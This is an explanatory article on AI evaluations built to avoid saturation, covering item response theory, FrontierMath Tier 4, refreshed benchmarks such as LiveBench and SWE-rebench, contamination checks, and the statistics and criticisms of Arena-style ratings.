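# AI evaluations designed never to saturate: open problems, forecasts, ratings, time horizons and refreshed tests

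## What does it mean for an AI evaluation to have no ceiling?

An AI evaluation measures what an AI model can do. Usually, researchers write a few hundred or a few thousand questions, give every model the same ones, and report the percentage that each model answers correctly. Each question, task or problem is an *item*, and a set of items that stays the same for every model is a *fixed test set*. Most well-known AI benchmarks are fixed test sets.

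A percentage score can't exceed 100, and strong models now come close to that within two years of a test's release, sometimes within months. Researchers have therefore built evaluations with no maximum score, an endless supply of questions, or problems nobody has yet solved. People use "no ceiling" to describe all three properties, but an evaluation can have any of them and still fail to separate the best models from one another.

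### How a fixed test set wears out

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics, went through the typical life cycle. The best model scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and by then AI companies were giving up on reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical maximum is near 93%. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences this small could be noise.

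A test is *saturated* when the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require both that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores approach the highest level the test seems to allow. They call it *stagnation* when models bunch together well below that level, because a new kind of model may still move ahead of the others. For each of 60 language benchmarks, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise expected from the test's size. They counted 29 as saturated, and older benchmarks fared worse.

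That count is less reliable than it looks. The index behind it measures only how close together the top five scores are, so it can also be high for a benchmark that has stagnated. The index also treats a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full *n* instead, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same saturation band. The ordering of the benchmarks hardly changed, however, so the finding that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated is more reliable than the count of 29.

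FrontierMath Tier 4 is the clearest recent case. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created FrontierMath in 2024 with more than 60 mathematicians and funding from OpenAI, because older mathematics tests had stopped separating the leading models. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, a harder level. The problem writers, mostly professors and postdocs, each spent some weeks on a small research project and turned the result into one question that a computer could mark, as 量子位 (QbitAI)'s *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) describes. Of the 50 problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two as public samples and 48 as the private set used for scoring.

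When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best score was about 5%. Wolf (2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*) reports 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini (three of 48 problems) and zero for most other leading models. For a while, Epoch wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. GPT-5 Pro then solved six problems, or 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.2 Pro solved fifteen, or 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only problem no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

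The later scores in that climb come from a slightly different test than the earlier ones. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Mathematicians went through them, and Epoch released a second version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that twelve Tier 4 problems were corrected and seven deleted, leaving 43, two of them public. Astra's 97.6% is therefore 40 of the 41 non-public problems. If the errors had made all nineteen affected problems impossible to get right, the highest possible score on the original fifty would have been about 62%. Some of the jump from 38% may therefore come from the revisions.

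Saturation often occurs with *contamination*, the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data, but the two are separate problems. Contamination raises a model's score without making it more able. In research mathematics, contamination can be hard to distinguish from ability. Following the mathematician Terence Tao, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum in *FrontierMath Erdős*, from reproducing a solution in the literature towards recombining known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it.

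A common check for contamination is to compare scores on old items with scores on items too recent for the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports such a comparison for ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built from the vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Either contamination or a harder batch of vulnerabilities would produce drops like these, and a reader can't determine the cause from the scores alone.

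The evidence from Tier 4 is against contamination. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 scored problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference isn't statistically significant. At least up to that model, the held-out problems stayed secret and scores still rose. This fits the broader finding by Akhtar and colleagues that private test data did little to delay saturation, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

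### Why scores near the maximum carry little information

The mathematics here comes from *item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing. These models take a table of who solved what and estimate the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the items at the same time, on one common scale, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains. The simplest version, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applies to language models, has one number θ for a model's ability and one number *b* for an item's difficulty:

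$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

so the gap between ability and difficulty is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Its unit is the *logit*. A gain of one logit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, wherever the model started.

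How much a gain in ability raises a model's percentage score depends heavily on where the model started. On a test of 200 equally difficult items, a gain of one logit lifts a model from 50% to 73%, which is 46 more correct answers. The same gain lifts a model from 95% to 98%, which is about six more.

| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Expected score | Correct out of 200 | Standard error of the ability estimate (logits) |
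|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 73% | 146 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 176 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 95% | 191 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 98% | 196 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 99% | 199 | 0.87 |

On a 200-item test, a gap of six items is hard to tell from luck. The standard error of a score *s* on *n* items is roughly √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*), and a difference between two models is usually treated as real when it exceeds 1.96 times its own standard error. The gap between 50% and 73% is nearly five standard errors, but the gap between 95% and 98% is only about 1.7, so it falls short even though the underlying improvement is identical. Reaching the threshold would take about 280 items for the stronger pair and 33 for the weaker pair.

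The problem is worse on Tier 4, which has only 41 scored problems. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, or 36 problems, against Astra's 40. If the two sets of answers are independent, the gap would have to be about eleven percentage points to be statistically significant, and it is just under ten. For the older Claude Fable 5, 量子位 reports 90.2% and OpenAI reports 87.8%, a difference of one problem.

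A perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability, θ. If a model answers all 200 questions correctly, a higher θ always fits the result slightly better, so the examiner learns that the model is above some level but not how far above. If it answers none correctly, a lower θ always fits slightly better, and the examiner learns only that the model is below some level.

An item yields the most information about a model when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, a relation that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses to analyse the items of an existing benchmark. Items that are far too easy or too hard for the model yield almost none. Every evaluation therefore has a *measuring range*, the span of ability within which it can tell models apart, which depends on the difficulty and number of its items. Real tests mix easy and hard items, which widens this range but doesn't remove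 its limits. The range can be hard to estimate in practice because, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, difficulty estimates based on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those based on the large human samples of ordinary testing.

### Three properties that people call "no ceiling"

A scale with no maximum is the easiest of them to obtain. The logit scale already is one, since θ can be any number, but converting MMLU results into logits would leave the test just as saturated. Ratings, dollars earned and hours of human work are more natural scales without a maximum, but measuring them still requires a set of opponents, a simulated market or a collection of tasks. When the evaluation group METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the length of task that the model can complete, it got about 12 hours,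 with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. Lee explains that the interval was so wide because METR's hardest tasks took people only about 30 hours. Saturation makes scores on a percentage scale bunch up under the maximum, but on a scale without a maximum it makes them spread out, with very wide error bars.

Other evaluations can be refreshed with new questions. This guards well against contamination, since a model can't have memorised questions that didn't exist during its training, but it doesn't by itself make the test harder. If each month's questions have the same difficulty *b*, a model three logits above *b* will score 95% every month. To measure stronger models, somebody has to write harder questions and be sure of the answers, which takes a lot of work. Even with professors writing the problems for Tier 4, about two in five of the original fifty needed correction or removal.

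The remaining property is having items harder than any yet solved. FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski and Bloom built for Epoch, consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. No model will saturate this test soon. But of the five models they tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none. Those four may differ a great deal in mathematical ability, but the test can't measure the difference, because in August 2026 most models were below the bottom of its measuring range.

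Unsolved items have a further difficulty, which is that nobody knows how hard they are. Item response theory can't help, because it needs some successes to work from. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to get around this by computing difficulty from the way an item is made. His items are sequences to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the rule is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The examiner starts from the rule and so knows the answer. The difficulty of the item, in bits, is

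$$Kt = \min_p \{\, c(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) \,\}$$

where *p* is a description of a rule that produces the right continuation, *c*(*p*) is the cost in bits of that description for a reader who has already seen the sequence, and τ(*p*) is the number of tokens that a small reference model uses to carry it out. A systematic search for the rule takes up to 2^*c*(*p*) · τ(*p*) steps, so each additional bit doubles the search.

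This test has all three properties. Its scale runs from zero to infinity, its generator can produce new items on demand, and some of those items are beyond every current model. But its measuring range is finite, because the items whose correctness Hernández-Orallo could certify extend only to about 190 bits above the strongest of the twelve models he tested, though that is well beyond what any of them can do. Across the battery, harder items tended to get lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.79), but it is unknown how well the bits track difficulty where every model fails, since there are no successes to check the ordering against.

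### Seven kinds of evaluation and three standards for comparing them

Evaluations with at least one of these properties come in seven main kinds:

- In refreshed question pools, the organisers replace old items with new ones on a schedule.
- In ratings, judges compare the outputs of two models at a time, and a statistical model turns the wins and losses into one strength number per model.
- In games and in challenges set by rival models, the difficulty comes from the opponent, and so rises as opponents improve.
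- In environments scored by outcome, a model runs a business, speeds up a program or makes its way through a simulated world, and the score is the money, the speed or the progress.
- Time horizons express a model's ability as the length of task, in hours of human work, that it is likely to complete.
- In forecasting tests, models give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet.
- In tests made of unsolved research problems, a model has to find something that no one has found, and a program or an expert checks it.

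The fixed test set is the natural baseline for all seven, and three standards matter most in the comparison. *Comparability over time* means that a score from one year can be compared with a score from another. A fixed test set achieves this, at least in principle, by keeping the items constant, but both the items and the testing conditions can change. On Tier 4, Epoch AI raised the number of tokens a model may use tenfold in November 2025 and replaced the problems seven months later. Where the items change by design, somebody has to put the scores on one scale afterwards. This is called linking, and it usually relies on items or models that the versions share.

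*Interpretability* means that a reader can tell from the score what the model can do. A score of 40 problems out of 41 is clear enough to anyone who has seen the problems, but percentages from different tests are hard to compare. In April 2026 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, was 44.7%, and Lee notes that there is no obvious way to say how much harder the newer test is.

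*Cost* covers the money, labour and computing needed to build an evaluation, run it, grade the answers and maintain it. A fixed test set requires most of its human labour at the start, and a program can often do the marking. Unsolved problems need no answer key, but attempts at them are expensive. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each model $300 per problem, or up to $20,400 for all 68, and four of the five models scored zero.

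## Does replacing the questions keep a test informative?

Refreshed question pools are the closest of the seven kinds of evaluation to a fixed test set. A model answers questions, a program usually marks the answers, and the score is a percentage. Organisers can replace old questions by collecting newly published material, writing a program that generates questions, or asking people to write questions that current models get wrong. Questions about future events also never run out, but nobody can mark the answers until the events have happened.

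### One refresh cycle, from bug report to retired item

The most common way to replace questions is to collect published material. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) has about 1,000 questions, many from recent mathematics competitions, news articles, data sets and scientific papers. In one task, a program puts spelling mistakes into the abstract of a new paper, and the model must restore the original. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) took problems from programming contests. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics competitions within hours or days of each one.

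The whole cycle is easiest to follow in *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), a test of software repair. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. People report bugs and missing features there as *issues*, and programmers respond with *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to the code. The team downloaded about 450,000 pull requests, each linked to an issue, from more than 30,000 projects written mainly in Python. In the finished test, a model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the change, and has to write the repair.

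The team compares each issue's creation date with each model's release date. If the issue is older than the model, the leaderboard marks the result as possibly contaminated.

Filtering removed most of the raw material. The team kept about 153,400 pull requests that the projects had accepted, that changed one to 15 files, and that added or altered automatic tests. A language model then read each project's installation files and wrote instructions for getting the old code to run. The instructions worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.

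The original programmers' tests serve as the answer key. A program runs them on the code before and after the programmers' repair. A task is valid only if at least one test fails before the repair, every failing test passes after it, and no test that passed before now fails. 21,336 tasks remained, about one for every 21 pull requests, and the team chose 294 of them for the benchmark.

A test eventually has to drop its old questions. White and colleagues replace about a sixth of LiveBench at each monthly update, so the whole test turns over in roughly six months. They retire the oldest and easiest tasks first. They hold back the newest questions for a month, so a sixth of the test is always private.

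Automation makes it practical to replace a test's questions regularly. Getting old software to run takes the most work, and for one earlier data set it took people more than 200 hours. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, gave this job to an AI agent. When the agent installs the other software that a project needs, it is limited to versions that existed at the time. Their test, SWE-bench-Live, began with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, and they planned to add more every month.

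The drawback is that nobody looks closely at each task. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to predict whether people would find an issue clear enough to solve, and it agreed with human annotators 79% of the time. But always guessing the most common label would have been right 80% of the time, because 329 of the 413 issues in that check had it. The model did a little better than constant guessing at predicting whether the tests were fair to a correct solution, with 67% against 56%. Some tasks are therefore probably impossible, and nobody knows the highest achievable score.

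### Items from a program, and items written to defeat a model

A program can produce new questions much faster than people publish them. LiveBench already includes some program-generated questions, such as logic puzzles in which a model has to work out from a few clues who in a line of people has which hobby. Adding people and attributes makes these puzzles harder. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 100 question generators, covering algebra, logic, geometry, games and other fields, each with a program that checks the answers. The supply of questions is practically unlimited and their difficulty is adjustable, and in 2025 the leading models still did badly on the hard settings.

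However, Stojanovski and colleagues built the library largely for training models, and *TRON* (2026), which presents 520 similar generators for visual puzzles, describes this as an established use. A model trained on a million puzzles from a generator has had extensive practice with that type of puzzle, even if the next one is new. Its score may therefore be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems. Balunovic and colleagues make a similar objection to tests that alter the details of old mathematics problems, because the altered problems still require the same reasoning.

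An older idea is to have people write test items against a current model. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a platform where people write examples, see how the model answers, and try to find ones it gets wrong. The examples get harder as models improve, without anyone having to plan it, but they also take more work to write. In the later rounds of one such data set, writers got a wrong answer from the model in fewer than one attempt in ten. In another, each valid example took longer to write as the models got stronger, and people also did worse at answering the examples.

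*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that the items also depend on which model the writers were trying to fool. The writers may concentrate on a few of that model's weaknesses, or fill the test with rare cases. An equally able model that makes different mistakes will then score higher, because the writers didn't look for its mistakes.

### What happens to scores at the training cutoff

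If a test's questions are dated, an examiner can score a model separately on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Where the developer hasn't published a cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. A model that has memorised old problems should do well on the earlier questions and worse on the later ones.

The sharpest drop they found was in a 33-billion-parameter coding model that DeepSeek released in 2023. Its base version solved about 60% of the problems published in May of that year on LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and almost none of those published in September. There were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, but the drop is far too large to be bad luck. Another model, Codestral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

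A drop could also mean that the later problems were harder, so the comparison needs a control, and Jain and colleagues had two. First, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop on the same problems. If LeetCode had become much harder, their scores would have fallen too. Second, all the models' scores stayed fairly steady on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, except perhaps in the first two months. Together, these results are hard to explain unless DeepSeek's training data included LeetCode problems.

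Balunovic and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with the AIME, an American school competition of 30 problems a year, using human contestants as the control. They treated a 2024 score and a 2025 score as equivalent if both put a student at the same percentile. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 problems than the equivalent of their 2025 scores, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition.

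A recent date doesn't guarantee that a problem is new, though. The team searched online for the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and found similar versions of eight. These were mostly easy, and the team judged that they didn't affect the overall results.

Comparing a refreshed test with a separate fixed one is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran the same agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on their own new tasks and on SWE-bench Verified, a fixed set of 500 software repairs. It solved 19.25% of the new tasks and 43.2% of the old ones, and they suspected that models had overfitted to the old test. That may explain part of the gap, but people had checked the SWE-bench Verified tasks by hand for clarity and fairness, and no one had checked the new ones. The agent also did slightly better on new issues from eight projects that SWE-bench had used than on issues from other projects (23.0% against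 18.9%), but with only 216 tasks in the smaller group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### When the new items are easier or harder

A model's score may rise after a test is updated simply because the new questions are easier. Something like this seems to have happened on SWE-rebench in early 2026. The January scores in the table below come from AI-Radar, a news site, and the February scores come from AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*.

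| Model | 48 tasks from January | 57 tasks from February |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |

Someone who compared GLM-5's February score with Claude Opus 4.6's January score would conclude that GLM-5 was clearly better, although GLM-5 was behind in both months. The new tasks aren't the only possible cause of the jump. According to AI Productivity, the organisers also removed an 80-step limit per task and some ready-made demonstrations in that update. The batches are also small, so even if both months' tasks came from a pool of constant difficulty, a model's month-to-month change in score would have a standard error of nearly ten percentage points. Since every model attempts the same tasks, a batch that happens to be easy raises all their scores together.

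Zhang and colleagues, who maintain one of these tests, split its tasks by the quarter in which each issue appeared, from early 2024 to early 2025, and found that their best agent's success rate changed only modestly. This suggests that average difficulty is fairly stable across a few hundred tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about a monthly batch of fifty.

White and colleagues keep at most 50 models on the LiveBench leaderboard and run all of them on the 200 or so new questions each month. Rankings within one update are therefore fair, however hard the questions are, but a score from last year isn't comparable with one from today.

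Human percentiles, as in MathArena, do allow comparisons between years, which makes them the strongest of these replies. But they require many people to take the same test, and Balunovic and colleagues had no human results for two of their four main competitions. Percentiles are also less informative when a model outscores nearly everyone. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME, where the top 1% of contestants scored 84.4%. Rankings are less of a worry, since AIME, HMMT and a third competition, CMIMC, put the models in similar orders (rank correlations above 0.8). The usual way to make the scores themselves comparable is statistical linking.

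### Fresh questions can still be too easy

If the maintainers manage to keep the difficulty constant, the test will saturate as models improve. Most dated sources provide roughly constant difficulty. Contest organisers write problems for students, and programmers report whatever bugs they find, so the items don't get harder when a stronger model comes out.

LiveCodeBench's problems have already become too easy. In 2024 the best models solved almost none of the hard contest problems, so Jain and colleagues left those out. They took only the beginners' contests from AtCoder and the two lowest divisions from Codeforces, another contest site. This suited the models of the time. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 is first with 90.5% on *LiveCodeBench*, a leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, and 35 other models score between 85% and 90%. The small GPT-5 Mini (86.6%) is ahead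 of the much later GPT-5.6 Sol (82.6%), which suggests that the order near the top no longer follows general ability. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

LiveCodeBench has also stopped adding problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, a wiki, version 6 was still the latest release in July 2026, and its 1,055 problems end in April 2025. The benchmark is now in effect a fixed test set, so a model trained on later data may have seen every problem, and nobody can compare its scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) started a separate series with harder problems, including some from the international olympiad. SWE-bench Verified, a fixed test, has reached the same point as LiveCodeBench: its top score is 97.0%, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is also archived.

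The LiveBench team planned for harder questions from the start. White and colleagues aimed for tasks on which the top models would succeed 30% to 70% of the time, and the best overall score at publication was 64.7%. Around the turn of 2026 the organisers overhauled the test, partly to make it harder to game, and AIgazine reports that Claude 4.5 Opus then led with an average of 76.2%. It scored 94.5% in mathematics, which was close to saturation, but only 63.3% in agentic coding. The rise from 64.7% to 76.2% doesn't measure progress, because the questions had changed.

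MathArena's maintainers changed the kind of problem they used. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on the four main competitions in 2025, and Balunovic and colleagues expected saturation as early as 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that the platform has since added proofs in Lean and research-level questions from new mathematics papers, and expanded its use of written proofs. By then GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof competition, and 74% on the research-level questions. Even on the June 2026 set of 49 questions from new papers, LLM Reference lists the best model, Claude Opus 5, at about 91%.

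## How are models ranked when there is no answer key?

Refreshed tests like LiveBench and SWE-rebench need an answer key or a program that can check answers. Most chatbot requests have neither, since there is no single correct cover letter or holiday plan. Ratings work without them because a judge only has to pick the better of two models' answers to the same request. Nobody has to write test questions or reference answers, and the requests change as people's interests change.

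People are also steadier when they compare two answers than when they grade one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when voters picked a winner, the stronger model's share of those votes showed no trend in 2024. An approval score would have made these models seem to be getting worse.

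### From a vote to a rating

The best-known ratings come from Arena, a website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. A visitor types any request and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. The organisers discard conversations that mention a model's name or its maker. They pair models of similar strength more often, because it takes the most votes to tell which of them is better.

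The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, gives each AI model a strength θ. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

This is the formula from item response theory again, with the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared even if they were never matched against each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

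Arena publishes the strengths on the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess players:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

Here *R* is the published rating, and one logit equals about 174 points. With a 400-point lead, the higher-rated model has ten-to-one odds of winning. With a 100-point lead, it wins about 64% of contests (1/(1 + 10^−0.25)). The table also shows roughly how many direct votes between two models are needed for a lead of each size to exceed 1.96 standard errors.

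| Lead in points | Contests won by the higher-rated model | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 4,600 |
| 25 | 54% | 740 |
| 50 | 57% | 190 |
| 100 | 64% | 50 |
| 200 | 76% | 14 |
| 400 | 91% | 6 |

A tie counts as half a win for each side. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every model would leave all the predictions the same. A rating of 1,500 is therefore meaningless until someone fixes one model's rating by hand as a reference. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analysed Chatbot Arena data in which the rating of an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, was fixed at 1,114. One number per model also can't represent intransitivity, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

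Chatbot Arena originally used Elo's own method, which updates the ratings after every contest. The winner gains *K*(1 − *P*) points and the loser loses the same number, where *P* is the winner's predicted chance of winning and *K* scales the change. The final ratings depend on the order of the contests. Suppose two models start at 1,000 points, with *K* at 32, and each beats the other once. The first winner gains 16 points, then loses 17.5 in the second contest because it was the favourite, and finishes about three points behind the other model.

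Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once would give both models the same rating. Elo updates give recent games more weight, which makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but many AI models never change after release. Chiang and colleagues switched to the Bradley–Terry fit because it gives better statistical estimates, though people still call the results Elo scores. *Ranking Unraveled* also reports that Elo updates produce inconsistent rankings.

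### Arena's votes and its current ranking

Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes by January 2024. Arena now counts more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users. It has also become a company that sells evaluations to AI developers and others, so some of the firms it ranks may be its customers.

Arena has also changed how it collects votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in March 2026 the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models, and that the votes from these contests have counted since May. The contests brought in longer and harder requests, but they also introduced two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its maker had also produced the earlier answers in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula so that the fit attributes these effects to the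 biases rather than to the model's strength.

It handles style in the same way. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction for an answer's length and its number of headers, bold phrases and lists. On difficult requests, the correction tied Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ChatGPT-4o for first place and moved Llama 3.1 405B up to third. The correction removes an average effect, so it doesn't distinguish long answers that are padded from long answers that are thorough. It also doesn't cover features that nobody has counted, such as flattery or emojis.

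Google's Gemini 4 models led the text ranking for the week ending 22 November 2026, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,527 points from 4,262 votes, with a margin of error of ±10 points. Gemini 4 Argon scored 1,520 ± 5 from 27,193 votes, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 1,513 ± 9.

Chiang and colleagues proposed a ranking rule that accounts for these margins. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose lower limit is above its own upper limit. With the published margins, all three Gemini models share first place.

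### Picking the best of 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena and draws on about two million contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models were on the leaderboard. They found that a few large developers had tested many unreleased variants under code names and published only the scores they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the site leading up to the release of Llama 4.

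Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. If 27 copies of one model each have a 95% margin of error of ±10 points, luck alone will put the highest score about 10 points above the model's true strength. Arena replied with a similar figure of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, but said the effect shrinks to zero as new votes come in after release. It also said that every developer could test unreleased models under rules that had been public since March 2024.

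An advantage of 11 points is small on the Elo scale, but scores at the top of the table are now so close that it would have moved November's tenth-placed model up to fourth. Arena promised to mark such scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, though only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

New votes don't remove all the advantage, because the variants usually differ. If one has a tone or layout that Arena's voters particularly like, it will keep its lead. The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first replies avoided this point, and that the system encourages companies to optimize for the leaderboard. In its longer reply, Arena described finding the best variant as a benefit to developers and users, but that depends on how closely its voters' preferences match what other users need.

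Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to contest data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. Arena objected that this undercounted open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. The two groups together received 38.6%.

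Access matters because developers can train on the data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge. The experiment shows that training on Arena's requests helps a model with similar requests, but not how much its rating from human votes would rise.

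The researchers wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, limit each developer to about three private variants at a time, and give all developers' models fair exposure. They also asked it to be open about removing models, because they found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing in contests without notice, while the official list of removed models had 47.

### How few votes can change the order

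Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. In one set of Chatbot Arena data, deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, replaced the top model. They chose those two from tens of thousands because they mattered most, and so few votes can change the leader only when the top models have nearly equal scores. The result is a good reason not to treat first place as a finding, but it is only weak evidence against the ranking as a whole. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written requests, were harder to change this way.

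Deliberately manipulating the rankings takes more effort. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes simulations in which an attacker adds 20,000 votes and can see which models are competing. Voting only in the target model's contests raised it about four places on average. Voting in every contest raised it about ten, because the Bradley–Terry fit links all the ratings and an attacker can also push rivals down. The real site hides the models' names, so an attacker would first have to recognise the models from their answers. Chiang and colleagues proposed comparing each visitor's votes with the site's history to spot abnormal voting.

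Ratings based on honest votes can also mislead, because they average over people who want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of voters rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In another, tastes are mixed, but everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Both populations produce the same results in every pairing, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is identical. The top three models include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of voters like least.

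### Professional work, with AI judges

GDPval-AA applies the same kind of rating to office work. It uses tasks from GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. The tasks require work products such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. In the original GDPval, according to Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks a model's work and a human professional's work without being told which is which.

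Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, replaced both the human expert and the human competitor with AI models. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives each model a command line and web browsing. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model has up to 250 turns to complete each of the 220 tasks. One of three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) then sees the instructions, the reference files and two models' submissions, labelled only A and B, and decides which better fulfils the task. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1,600 points.

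Both replacements make the test cheaper to repeat and remove the upper limit on its scores. A model that beat the human professional every time would score 100% on the original test, whereas a rating against other models can keep rising. However, a GDPval-AA rating no longer shows how a model compares with a person.

Converting ratings to a bounded scale can reintroduce a ceiling. For its overall index, Artificial Analysis converts ratings from AA-Briefcase, a newer office-work test, to a scale on which a rating of 500 counts as zero and 2,500 as the maximum. It says it may move these limits as models improve.

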